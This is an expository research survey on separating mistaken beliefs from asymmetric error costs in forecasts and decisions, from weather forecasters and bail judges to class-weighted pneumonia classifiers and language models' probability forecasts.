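An analyst who applied the flexible-loss test to years of high inflation would find an α below 0.5 and conclude that the staff were more afraid of overprediction than underprediction. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu don't claim that feedback fully explains the Fed's record. The model may not even apply, because the staff start from an assumed path for interest rates and may not try to predict how policymakers will respond to the forecast. But the possibility of feedback is enough to undermine tests of rationality and estimates of loss functions wherever people act on a forecast in ways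 that change the outcome.

### Rain probabilities from the Weather Channel

Forecasts don't affect whether it rains, so feedback can't explain bias in rain forecasts. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) covers about 169,000 forecasts collected from the channel's website over 14 months for 42 places across the United States. On the 4,930 occasions when the site gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts averaged 23%, but rain fell in 18% of cases. This gap was about three times as large in the warm half of the year as in the cool half.

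The channel's errors don't match what a simple preference for false alarms over misses would produce. Such a preference would be understandable, since a viewer who carries an umbrella for nothing is probably less annoyed than one who gets soaked after a dry forecast. But as the second section showed, weighting misses more heavily than false alarms in a proper loss multiplies the odds of every forecast by the same amount. Reporting 20% when the true frequency is 5.5% multiplies the odds by about 4.3. If the same multiplier applied everywhere, rain would have followed the channel's 60% forecasts only about 26% of the time. Instead, its same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

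Bickel and Kim worked closely with Bruce Rose, a meteorologist and software designer at the channel, and their explanation is mostly about software. The channel's forecasters edited probabilities indirectly, by changing a verbal description, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". An algorithm then made the smallest changes to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. The system counted any probability up to 29% as dry, so it appears to have treated all probabilities in that range as nearly interchangeable.

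The forecasts that people rarely edited were skewed in other ways. Eight days ahead, the computer gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times, and its forecasts were less accurate than always forecasting the average frequency of rain. The human forecasters improved on the computer overall, even though their editing introduced the bias at the low end.

*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), a larger follow-up, compared almost 13 million forecasts from the Weather Channel, the National Weather Service and a third provider between 2008 and 2010, and found much less of that bias. Rain followed the Weather Channel's 20% forecasts 17% of the time in *TWC Southeast* and 18% in *TWC Central*, two regional tables based on these data. These figures aren't exactly comparable with the earlier 5.5%, because they combine forecasts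 made one to nine days ahead, while the 5.5% covers only same-day forecasts.

Bickel and Kim attribute no motive to the forecasters. Their account of the software explains the exaggerated chance of rain without a deliberate policy, but it doesn't rule out a commercial reason for leaving the software alone. The channel could have noticed that its low probabilities were too high and decided that viewers wouldn't mind. The forecasts would look the same if the channel had overlooked the problem, so an observer would have to find out what its managers knew and why they kept the software.

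## Human decision-makers whose cases or payoffs vary

An archive of forecasts contains only the cases that came up, under the penalties the forecaster faced at the time. Courts often provide more variation by assigning similar cases to different judges roughly at random, and experimenters can create it by changing what people see or the penalties for their mistakes. An observer can use this variation to separate mistakes from preferences, but only by knowing or assuming that some of it affects only one of the two.

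### Judges deciding whom to release

After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. The main risk is that the defendant will fail to appear in court. A judge who detains many people who would have appeared may be misjudging that risk, or may consider a missed court date far worse than a needless detention. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a test that can sometimes rule out every explanation based on how the judge weighs these two errors.

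Let M be the loss from releasing someone who fails to appear and F the loss from detaining someone who would have appeared. As with flood warnings, the judge minimizes expected loss by detaining anyone whose risk of failing to appear is above t = F/(F + M) and releasing anyone below it. If the judge's beliefs are accurate, at most a share t of any large group of released defendants will fail to appear, and at least a share t of any large group of detained defendants would have. This holds even if the judge noticed things at the hearing that never reached the record, as with the flood office's unpublished gauge readings.

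Rambachan then divides the recorded characteristics into two sets. Those in the first, such as race, may affect both the predicted risk and the threshold. Those in the second, such as a history of missed court dates, may affect the predicted risk but not the threshold. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. Among defendants who match on the first set, a single threshold has to account for every decision, so for any two groups A and B,

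failure rate of those released from A ≤ t ≤ failure rate that those detained from B would have had

If the rate on the left is higher than the rate on the right, the judge has misranked the two groups. Detaining more people from A and releasing more from B would have served the judge's own goals better, whatever the two costs are. Rambachan proves that nothing else in the data can show that the judge made a mistake, because without misrankings, some threshold and some private information would make the decisions optimal with accurate beliefs.

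Without the restriction, each type of defendant could have its own threshold, and almost any pattern of decisions would pass the test. Similarly, stakes that vary with the outcome can explain any set of choices.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have appeared in court. Without assumptions about these unseen outcomes, an observer could suppose that the judge had perfect foresight and detained only people who would have failed to appear, in which case the judge cannot have misranked anyone.

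Rambachan narrows the possibilities by comparing judges. New York assigns judges to shifts on a rotating calendar, and lawyers have little influence over who hears a case, so judges in the same court at similar times should see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 95% of a low-risk group, and 8% of the whole group are released and then fail to appear. The group's failure rate can be at most 13%, even if the remaining 5% would all have failed to appear.

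A stricter judge releases 70% of an equivalent group, and 5% of the whole group are released and fail to appear. That leaves at most 8% of the group who were detained and would have failed to appear. Since the judge detained 30% of the group, at most 27% of the detained would have failed to appear. Suppose that 35% of the people this judge released from a high-risk group failed to appear. The judge's threshold would have to be at least 35% and at most 27%, which is impossible.

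The judges in this calculation can have different preferences and notice different things about defendants, as long as they face the same mix of defendants. Rambachan checked whether a judge's leniency was related to the defendants' recorded characteristics and found no significant relationship, except among young black defendants.

### How many judges failed

In a 2022 working paper with the same title, Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013. Together they heard 243,118 cases and released about 74% of the defendants. The recorded characteristics divide defendants into more than 134,000 types, and the full sample has only about four cases of each, far too few to compare. So Rambachan trained a model to predict failure to appear from the outcomes of defendants released by other judges, and used it to sort defendants into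 ten levels of risk. The test compared the defendants each judge released from the riskier half with those the same judge detained from the safer half.

| Characteristics that may affect the judge's threshold | Judges who fail at the 5% level | Judges who fail after correction for testing 25 judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

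The correction limits the chance of wrongly failing any judge to 5%. The published version also reports the result as at least 20% of judges, which in the working paper means five of the 25 busiest. The test did not include the other 240 judges in the sample. Among the 25, the figure is a minimum, because a judge can make many mistakes within a risk level without misranking the levels.

Discrimination by race or age cannot explain the failures in the third row, since that test allows a judge any threshold for each combination of race and age. More judges fail in the last row, even though letting the threshold vary with more characteristics should make the test easier to pass. Rambachan rebuilt the risk levels for each version of the test, so the new levels presumably exposed misrankings that the old ones had hidden.

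The largest misrankings all involved defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk, and most involved black defendants. Judges who failed seem to have treated the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. To measure this, Rambachan compares odds. Suppose two groups have true risks of 80% and 20%, or odds of 4 and 1/4, so the first group's odds are 16 times the second's. If a judge believes the risks are 67% and 33%, the believed odds differ by a factor of only 4, a quarter of the true factor. Wherever the data were informative about this fraction, they showed that the judge underestimated the difference in risk.

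But a judge who believes the risks are 75% and 43% also sees a factor of 4 between the odds. The method can reveal how a judge's errors differ between groups, but not their overall level. A judge who exaggerated every defendant's odds by the same factor could still pass the test because, as with the flood offices in the second section, the decisions would match those of an accurate judge with a higher cost ratio.

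Identifying mistakes also helps in deciding what to do about them. Rambachan estimated the effect of replacing the judges who failed with an algorithm. When the algorithm decided only the cases of the safest and riskiest defendants, it did at least as well as the judges at every cost ratio considered, and at some ratios it improved a worst-case measure of welfare by up to 20%. Replacing the judges entirely could lower that measure by up to 25%, perhaps because the judges had useful information about the remaining defendants that the algorithm lacked.

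### When preferences depend on more than the analyst allows

A judge who fails the test has violated at least one of a set of assumptions that includes the exclusion restriction. Suppose a judge detains a man charged with a violent crime who has never missed a court date, and releases a shoplifter who often misses them. This decision misranks the two men by their risk of failing to appear. But the judge may have predicted both men's behaviour correctly and detained the first to prevent another violent crime.

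Rambachan points out that New York asks judges to consider only the risk of failure to appear. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that decisions to release or jail people often involve more than the risk of reoffending. Judges might not follow New York's rule, and one who weighed other factors would have a hidden objective, which the test would record as a prediction mistake. Rambachan partly addresses this by letting the threshold depend on whether the charge is a felony, and by repeating the analysis with re-arrest counted alongside missed court dates, with similar results. Judges might still treat some felonies differently from others, or consider how detention would affect a defendant's children.

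Asking people what they believe avoids the restriction. *Prediction Errors, Incarceration, and Violent Crime* describes a survey in which prosecutors estimated how rates of violent re-arrest vary with age and criminal history. They underestimated how much the rate falls with age and overestimated how much it rises with criminal history. The researchers then linked the answers to cases that the prosecutors had received more or less at random. A survey measures the belief error itself, including its overall level, which Rambachan's method cannot do. In exchange, the observer has to trust that people answer honestly and use the same beliefs at work. (The prosecutors overreacted to criminal history, while the judges underreacted to risk as a whole, but the two studies concern different outcomes and different professions.)

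### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists have long tried to separate what people perceive from how they choose to respond. Their standard tool is signal detection theory. In its simplest form, a person gets noisy evidence on each trial and says "yes" when the evidence exceeds some level, called the criterion. Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence on trials where "yes" is correct and on trials where it is not, measured in standard deviations. An experimenter can calculate both from the hit rate, the share of "yes" trials that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate, the share of "no" trials that do:

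sensitivity d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z is the function written Φ⁻¹ in the first section. A lower c means that the person says "yes" more readily.

Many researchers have taken a change in c without a change in d′ as proof that only people's decisions changed. For instance, when two objects move towards each other on a screen, a sound at the moment they meet makes people more likely to report that the objects bounced instead of passing through each other. One team found that the sound changed c but not d′, and concluded that it affects decisions and not perception.

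Witt, Taylor and colleagues, in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, explain why this doesn't follow. They simulated people judging whether a line is long (7 cm) or short (5 cm) in the Müller-Lyer illusion, where outward-pointing tails make a line look longer. Perceived length varies with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, and a person calls a line long if it looks longer than a criterion of 6 cm. Without the illusion, the person calls 80% of the long lines and 20% of the short ones long. If the tails add 0.8 cm to the apparent length of every line, those rates rise to 93% and 43%. Sensitivity stays at 1.67, while c, the measure of bias, falls from 0 to −0.67. A person who doesn't experience the illusion but lowers the criterion to 5.2 cm gets the same rates.

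(Witt and colleagues describe the illusion as 13% of the line's length. Taken literally, that would stretch long lines more than short ones and raise d′ to about 1.88. The match is exact only for an equal shift, which is what their diagrams show.)

Someone might lower the criterion for two quite different reasons. The best policy is to say "long" when

odds of a long line × likelihood ratio of the evidence ≥ cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

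If long and short lines are equally common and both mistakes are penalized equally, the best criterion is 6 cm. It falls to about 5.2 cm if long lines are three times as common as short ones, or if they are equally common but missing a long line is penalized three times as heavily as a false alarm. An illusion, an expectation that long lines are more common, and a heavier penalty for misses can therefore all lead to a hit rate of about 93% and a false-alarm rate of about 43%. The illusion is a belief error, but the expectation is one only if long lines are not really three times as common.

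Experimenters can produce each of these shifts deliberately. *Adding noise can reduce response biases in addition to improving perceptual performance* describes an experiment that biased people's answers by making one class of letters four times as common as another. Penalties can also shift answers, but knowing that a penalty caused a shift does not show how it did so. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* gives the example of someone watching for a faint light who reports it more often once an experimenter fines them for each miss. Hits and false alarms both rise. Two out of three consciousness researchers asked about this example doubted that the person would actually see more lights. If the minority were right, the penalty would have changed the person's beliefs about what was there, and the shift would be a belief error.

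Better designs can remove some of this ambiguity. When people must tell a stimulus from no stimulus, an illusion that makes the stimulus look stronger raises hits but not false alarms, whereas a lower criterion raises both. Experimenters can also vary when people receive information. In *How Do Expectations Change Behavior?*, Jabar and Fougnie told people which colours to expect either before they saw the stimulus or only when they had to respond. In the second case, the expectation came too late to affect how they first perceived the colour.

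Changing the payoffs may not show whether people misjudge their own accuracy or weigh errors differently from the stated payoffs. Mamassian (2015) describes a timing experiment with ten participants in which one condition penalized responding too early and the other penalized responding too late. Participants were overconfident, as though they underestimated either the variability of their timing or the penalty for an error. How far they should shift their timing away from the penalty depends on both, so someone who shifts half as far as is ideal may think they are twice as steady as they are, or may give the penalty too little weight.

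### Pairs of beliefs and costs that call for the same behaviour

An experimenter who controls both the beliefs people should hold and the costs they face can change the two together. Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, used this to find out whether people have separate beliefs and costs in the first place. A prior is the distribution of values that a person expects before seeing any evidence. Sohn and Jazayeri call two pairs of priors and cost functions metamers if they require the same best behaviour. (The word comes from the study of colour, where metamers are different mixtures of light that look identical.)

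One of their experiments used interval timing. In a common version of this task, two flashes mark an interval, and the person tries to reproduce it by pressing a key the same length of time after the second flash. People measure time imprecisely, so their estimates are more accurate on average if they combine the measurement with knowledge of which intervals are common.

A simplified example shows how to build a metamer. Suppose that intervals average 800 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 100, that a person's measurements also have a standard deviation of 100, and that early and late responses are penalized equally. The best response is then halfway between the measurement and 800, so someone who measures 900 should respond at 850. If the average interval is instead 764 milliseconds and early responses are penalized 1.5 times as heavily as late ones, the halfway point falls to 832,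 but the unequal penalties make it best to respond 18 milliseconds later, which is again 850. The best response is also unchanged for every other measurement.

| Average interval | Cost of responding early relative to late | Best response to a measurement of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | 850 |
| 764 | 1 | 832 |
| 800 | 1.5 | 868 |
| 764 | 1.5 | 850 |

Once a person has settled into either metamer, their responses can't show which one they are in. Their responses during a switch between the two can help show whether they track the intervals and costs separately. Someone who found the right responses by trial and error, without tracking either, has no reason to change, because the same responses are still best. Someone who tracks both must relearn both. If they learn the new costs first, their response to a measurement of 900 will drift towards 868 before returning to 850. If they learn the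 new intervals first, it will drift towards 832 before returning.

Sohn and Jazayeri tested people's sensitivity to such transitions in two tasks where earlier researchers had explained behavior by assuming separate priors and costs. The results supported that explanation for interval timing but not for visuomotor rotation, where people learn to move a cursor that travels at an angle to their hand. The negative result is weaker evidence than the positive one, because a person who has separate priors and costs but learns both at the same speed would also show little or no drift.

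The negative result still raises the possibility that a person whose responses lean one way has only learned which responses work. Asking whether the lean comes from a wrong belief or an asymmetric penalty assumes that the person has a belief and a penalty that could change independently, and this person may have neither. Telling them the true frequencies might then have no effect, and changing the penalties might have none until enough new feedback had taught them a different response.

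### Running these designs on an AI system

Rambachan's test would be easier to run on an AI system than on a judge. A developer can give the system old cases whose outcomes are all known, which removes the need for random assignment and for bounds on missing outcomes. The exclusion restriction remains an assumption, but the developer can make it more believable, for example by attaching an invented code to each case and letting the system learn how often each code precedes the event. A penalty learned in earlier training is unlikely to depend on a code that did not exist then, so misrankings between codes would be good evidence of mistakes. A system that exaggerated all odds by the same factor would still pass the test.

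Hit and false-alarm rates are just as easy to collect from an AI system, but they are equally ambiguous there. Jabar and Fougnie's design looks more useful. Most language models process text from left to right, so a base rate stated after the evidence can't affect how the model first processed that evidence. A developer could compare the model's answers when the base rate comes first and when it comes last. This comparison only imperfectly separates the base rate's effect on processing the evidence from its effect on the answer, because the model can draw on the earlier text again when it answers.

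The metamer design requires a system that learns from feedback, either during further training or over a long series of examples. The developer could switch from one pair of costs and frequencies to the other partway through and look for a temporary drift. An experimenter can observe a person's first switch only once, but a developer can restore a saved copy of the system and repeat the switch as often as necessary, including with only the costs or only the frequencies changed.

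If the system no longer learns, the developer can state the two changes one at a time. In the timing example, stating only that intervals now average 764 milliseconds should move the answer from 850 to 832, and then stating the new penalties should move it back to 850. A system that had memorized its responses would stay at 850 throughout. A system that moved to 832 and stayed there would be using the stated frequencies but not the stated penalties, either because it ignores penalties altogether or because it still follows one of its own.

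## Classifiers trained with a known asymmetric loss

A developer who trains a classifier chooses its loss function, and so knows whether it penalizes one kind of error more than another. An analyst can therefore try to explain a skew from the classifier's outputs alone and then check the answer against the known loss. The economists who have done most of this work treat a classifier as if it first formed a belief and then chose a score to report, though they don't claim that it computes in those two steps.

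### Correcting a pneumonia detector

Caplin and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in 112,120 chest X-rays, about 1.3% of which were labeled as showing pneumonia. They repeated the training with β, the weight on pneumonia images, set to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. Setting β to 0.99 penalizes errors on pneumonia images 99 times as heavily as errors on other images, which is close to the weighting in an influential earlier detector.

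For each β, they trained 400 networks on different parts of the data and scored each image by averaging the scores from the 80 networks that had it in their test set. They then sorted the images into ten groups by score and plotted each group's average score against the share of its images that showed pneumonia. In such a plot, called a calibration curve, calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. The scores were close to the diagonal for β = 0.5, too high for 0.9, and much too high for 0.99.

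The scores were too high by almost exactly the amount that minimizes the weighted loss. Caplin and colleagues call scores loss-calibrated if the model could not reduce its loss by replacing any score with another for all the cases that received it. Suppose β is 0.99 and 2% of the images in a group have pneumonia. The odds are 1 to 49, and the weights multiply them by 99, so the best score is about 67%, which is badly miscalibrated but perfectly loss-calibrated. Reporting the calibrated score of 2% would make the group's expected loss about four times as high.

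An analyst who knows β can recover the belief behind a score a:

belief = (1 − β)a / (β + (1 − 2β)a)

With β = 0.99 and a = 0.67, this is 0.0067/0.333, or about 2%. The corrected scores lay close to the diagonal at all three weights. Caplin and colleagues show the fit in graphs but don't give a number for the remaining error. They also think averaging many networks helped, because single deep networks are often overconfident in ways the formula doesn't correct.

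Anyone who knows β can also measure a belief error. If a classifier's odds are 99 times too high and its developer trained it with β = 0.9, the weights explain a factor of 9. The remaining factor of 11 must have another cause, such as a wrong base rate.

### What an outsider could infer

An outsider who didn't know β could compare the odds implied by the scores with the odds in the outcomes. If the implied odds were 99 times too high in every group, class weighting with β = 0.99 would explain them. If the factor varied widely between groups, class weighting alone could not explain the scores, just as a single multiplier could not explain the Weather Channel's rain forecasts.

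However, a constant factor of 99 would also fit a detector with equal weights that overestimated the share of X-rays with pneumonia as 56% instead of 1.3%. Reading the training code would reveal β, but not necessarily the reason for it. The developers of the earlier detector seem to have chosen their weights both because pneumonia was rare in their data and because missing a case was dangerous.

Resampling the training data can distort the odds in the same way, as the second section noted, but developers don't always treat it as equivalent to weighting. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital warning system that gives rare events about 22 times the weight of non-events. Its designers refused to resample the data because that would distort the base rate. But in theory the weights distort the odds just as much, turning the average risk of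 4.4% into a raw score of about 50%. (A later calibration step can undo either distortion.)

The shape of the curve can also hide rebalancing that did occur. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* examined logistic regression models trained on data that researchers had rebalanced to make a rare event more common. The models greatly overestimated the probability of the event, as expected, and were no better at ranking cases by risk. Rebalancing also harmed the calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too spread out or too close together. In theory, changing the base rate shifts all the log-odds equally and leaves the slope unchanged, so an outsider who looked for that constant shift might wrongly conclude that nobody had rebalanced the data.

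The outsider's task is even harder without a formula for the loss. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, tried to infer how much image classifiers value a correct answer for each class. They used CIFAR-10, which has 6,000 small photographs in each of ten classes. Any single network would pass their test, so they compared 20 networks of the same design trained for different lengths of time. Even then, many sets of values fit equally well, and they reported the simplest.

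For one network design, correct answers on trucks were about 100 times as valuable as correct answers on ships under the fitted objective. With a slightly different schedule for reducing the learning rate, correct answers on ships were about 12 times as valuable as those on trucks. The schedule is unlikely to have changed the network's priorities so much, and the method was probably choosing almost arbitrarily among values that fit. Yet models of this kind predicted the accuracy of networks trained on noisy images to within six percentage points, so a fitted objective can predict behaviour well without being the true one.

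### Weights that leave no trace

A classifier trained with a very asymmetric loss may show no skew in its decisions. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the effect had largely disappeared. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test labels, about the same as the 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting points.

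This happens because a large network can learn to classify every training image correctly. It then no longer has to trade errors on cats against errors on dogs, and can reduce the loss on both by becoming more confident. For simpler networks, theory predicts that the boundary between the classes will settle as far as possible from the nearest training examples on each side, so its position depends on where the examples are, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) developed a more formal explanation in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

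Byrd and Lipton found that the effect also faded in BERT, an early language model, when they trained it to recognize paraphrases. They restored some of the effect with L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters and so limits how confident the network can become. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

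These results are compatible with those from the pneumonia detector, because Caplin and colleagues stopped training early, before the effect of the weights could fade. A network trained with weights of 256:1 can end up making decisions that suit equal penalties. Balanced decisions are therefore not evidence of a balanced training loss, and even an observer who reads the training code could be wrong about the revealed loss.

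### Whether training finds the best model for its loss

Loss-calibration concerns only how a classifier reports what it has learned, not whether it learned what would have been most useful under its loss. Caplin, Martin and Marx tested this in *Modeling Machine Learning* (*Journal of Economic Theory*, 2025) with pneumonia detectors trained at β = 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99.

Caplin and colleagues began with a model they call capacity-constrained learning, in which the algorithm chooses whatever gives the lowest loss from a fixed set of things it can learn. The algorithm could evidently learn what a detector learned at β = 0.7, so if the model is right, that knowledge should be no more useful under the β = 0.99 loss than what the algorithm learned by training on that loss. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted every detector's scores to suit the loss used to judge it.

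| Loss used to judge the detector | Trained at β = 0.7 | Trained at β = 0.9 | Trained at β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.7 | 0.03750 | 0.03752 | 0.03762 |
| β = 0.9 | 0.03349 | 0.03352 | 0.03362 |
| β = 0.99 | 0.01365 | 0.01366 | 0.01370 |

The detector trained at β = 0.7 had the lowest loss in every row, including the two for losses it had not trained on. Caplin and colleagues therefore rejected capacity-constrained learning (p = 0.001). The differences are very small, however. Under the β = 0.99 loss, the detector trained at 0.99 had a loss less than half a percent higher than the one trained at 0.7.

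A second model, costly learning, fitted better. It adds a hidden cost to each way of learning, so the algorithm may not learn something useful if the cost is too high. These costs might reflect, for example, a programmer's rule for when to stop training, and need not correspond to computing time or money.

The model is testable because swapping what two detectors have learned leaves their total hidden costs unchanged. If the algorithm was balancing losses against these costs, no swap should reduce the detectors' combined loss. The estimates narrowly passed this test. For the detectors trained at 0.7 and 0.9, a swap would increase one detector's loss by slightly more than it decreased the other's, with a difference of less than 1%. When Caplin and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data, the condition held exactly in only 53% of the samples. They point out that any other matching of detectors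 to losses would have failed, but the evidence for costly learning is still much weaker than the evidence against the simpler model.

An observer trying to infer a detector's loss function can therefore rely more on its scores than on its accuracy. Given what the detectors had learned, their scores were nearly optimal for their losses, so the weights could be inferred from them. The β = 0.99 detector was the least accurate of the three under all three losses, including its own, so looking for the loss under which it beat the others would not identify the one it was trained with. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in a working-paper version of *Modeling Machine Learning*, describe the idea that algorithms learn optimally for their loss as a "folk theory" with a shaky foundation.

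### Choosing and learning

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect when networks had to choose among many classes. They compared two ways of building a classifier for a user who cares 99 times as much about one class as about any other. In weighted training, the loss includes the 99:1 weights from the start. In the alternative, the developer trains the network with equal weights, then multiplies each score by its class weight and rescales the scores to add up to one.

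Both methods were scored by the weighted loss, which should favour the network trained on it. But for pneumonia, training without weights and adjusting afterwards did better at every epoch and in all five runs. The table gives the average of the best result from each run.

| Class with 99 times the weight | Loss after weighted training | Loss after equal weights and adjustment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
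| Pneumonia (X-rays) | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Pneumothorax (X-rays) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cardiomegaly (X-rays) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (X-rays) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

Infiltration was the weakest case, and the only one in which the worst run without weights did not beat the best run with them. The effect was also smaller on final classifications than on scores. Autor and colleagues measured how well the classifications served the user. This measure improved by about 6% for pneumonia but only from 0.988 to 0.989 for cats, even though the loss for cats fell by more than a quarter.

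Autor and colleagues explain the results by separating two tasks that the loss function governs, choosing and learning. Choosing means turning what the network has learned into a score, and the weights give the right incentive for that. Learning means finding image features that distinguish the classes. Heavy weights can weaken the incentive to learn, because they make a high score optimal over a wide range of estimated probabilities.

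Suppose a group of images has a 50% chance of pneumonia, and further training could divide it into one half with a 40% chance and the other with a 60% chance. If the two classes had equal weights of 0.5, this split would reduce the expected loss by about 0.010. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, it would reduce the loss by only about 0.0004, because the best score is close to 99% for both halves.

At very low probabilities the effect reverses. If training could split a group with a 1% chance into halves with 0% and 2% chances, the loss would fall by about 0.0043 with the heavy weights and 0.0035 with equal ones. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at the extremes. This makes their explanation less convincing for pneumonia, since most X-rays have a very low chance of showing it.

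Heavy weights may also do harm by making training depend on very few images. Only about 0.3% of the training images in this experiment, roughly 200, had a pneumonia label. Autor and colleagues considered a related statistical explanation, that equal weights give more precise estimates. They argue against it by noting that unweighted training did worse than weighted training when they left the scores unadjusted. But unadjusted scores would do badly under a 99:1 loss however precise the underlying estimates were, so that comparison doesn't rule the explanation out.

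### What a model failed to learn

If an asymmetric loss affects what a model learns, what it fails to learn might be evidence of its objective. This is an inference from the results above; neither Caplin and colleagues nor Autor and colleagues tested it. Two pneumonia detectors could both give odds that are 99 times too high for different reasons. One was trained with 99:1 weights. The other was trained with equal weights, but someone then mistakenly adjusted its scores for a population in which pneumonia was far more common. An observer could correct both sets of scores and compare them with those of a reference model trained with equal weights on the same data. The second detector should distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without it as well as the reference model, while the first might do slightly worse.

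The comparison wouldn't work if the wrong base rate came from the training data. Showing a network each pneumonia image 99 times as often has much the same average effect on training as multiplying that image's loss by 99, so it could leave similar gaps. A model can also learn poorly because it is too small, has too little data or stops training too soon. In the experiment with only two classes, the gap was less than half a percent, so an outsider without a closely matched reference model would be unlikely to detect it.

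A specific pattern of weaknesses would be better evidence than poor overall performance. If Autor and colleagues' explanation is right, a network trained with 99:1 weights should be unusually bad at telling a 40% chance from a 60% chance, but not at telling 0% from 2%. A generally weak network would not show that pattern, though one trained on resampled data might.

### From classifiers to general-purpose models

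Each of these classifiers was trained on one loss function and gave a numerical score that could be checked against thousands of labelled cases. A general-purpose language model usually goes through several training stages with different objectives, so a developer may have no single β to look up. Many of its answers are text without a probability attached, and many of the questions people ask it have no recorded outcome.

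Some objectives also make beliefs impossible to recover fully. Autor and colleagues prove that an analyst can recover beliefs from scores if the table of payoffs is invertible, meaning roughly that different beliefs always lead to different scores. Suppose a model gets full credit for naming either viral or bacterial pneumonia whenever a patient has one of the two. Its best scores then depend only on the combined probability of the two diseases, so even an analyst who knows the payoffs exactly can't recover which disease the model assigned the higher probability.

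Autor and colleagues analyze only classification, not settings in which a system acts repeatedly or interacts with people. They don't claim that their classifiers pursue goals of their own. A class weight is the same for every image, whereas a language model's hidden objective could affect its answers on only some topics. An analyst who fitted a single multiplier to all of the model's answers might find a mild general bias and miss a strong one on a particular topic.

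An observer can give a language model a new base rate and new penalties separately, as the previous section suggested, to see which one changes its answer. These classifiers don't allow that test, since the pneumonia detector, for example, takes only an image as input.

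## Language models' stated probabilities and the decisions they make

Unlike a pneumonia detector, a language model can state a probability, choose an action in the same case, and do both again when the prompt gives different penalties. Most research on the direction of language models' errors has used only the stated probabilities, and it has the same difficulties as research on human forecasters. Several studies from 2026 also use the models' decisions, which lets them estimate how heavily a model weighs different kinds of mistakes, but only if the model acts on the probability it states.

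### Forecasts that lean towards yes or no

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. All three models overestimated that probability on average, Claude by 7 percentage points, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini by 14. Some of the questions had resolved as early as 2019, so the answers could have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were nearly certain and right. Leaks pull forecasts towards the truth, so Spiro argues that the real overestimate is, if anything, larger.

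The models may have the wrong base rate, for instance because they don't account for how often the answer to the questions people write is no. Or their training may have rewarded saying yes. An average error can't distinguish these explanations.

Spiro favours the explanation that the models inherited their errors from training data. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' errors across five topics correlated with the models' errors at 0.87. But five topics are very few, and for questions that resolved later the correlation was −0.28. The models' errors also correlated with one another, at 0.77 on average, but this is weaker evidence than it seems for a shared cause over penalties specific to each company, because every model's error depends on the same outcomes. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, even if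 they had only ignorance in common.

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 and put them to six models. Asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 favoured yes, DeepSeek R1 was fairly balanced, and the others favoured no, including GPT-4o, which had leaned towards yes on Spiro's questions. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since Spiro compared probabilities with outcomes while Wu and colleagues looked at the mix of answers, but they don't suggest a fixed preference for yes or no.

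A lean towards "yes" or "no" on these questions is also hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues paired true statements with altered versions describing something that had not happened, and the altered versions made up 57% of the total. The correct share of "yes" answers therefore depended on how they built the test. The models were right only 45% to 53% of the time, so a model that leaned towards "yes" may have missed the alterations.

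All six models predicted that advances would come later than they did, with median errors from 4 months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. A model that predicts slow scientific progress should also tend to answer no, but GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 leaned towards yes. A single mistaken estimate of the pace of science would therefore not produce both results.

The late dates may not need a mistaken belief at all. Every advance in the test had already happened by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster correctly thinks that an advance is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next four years, and so predicts two years from now. If the test includes only advances that arrive within the first year, this forecaster will be about a year and a half too late on average, with sound beliefs and a symmetric loss. (Wu and colleagues also describe a forecast about a computer-use benchmark, made before the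 outcome, where every model was again too late. That is one case.)

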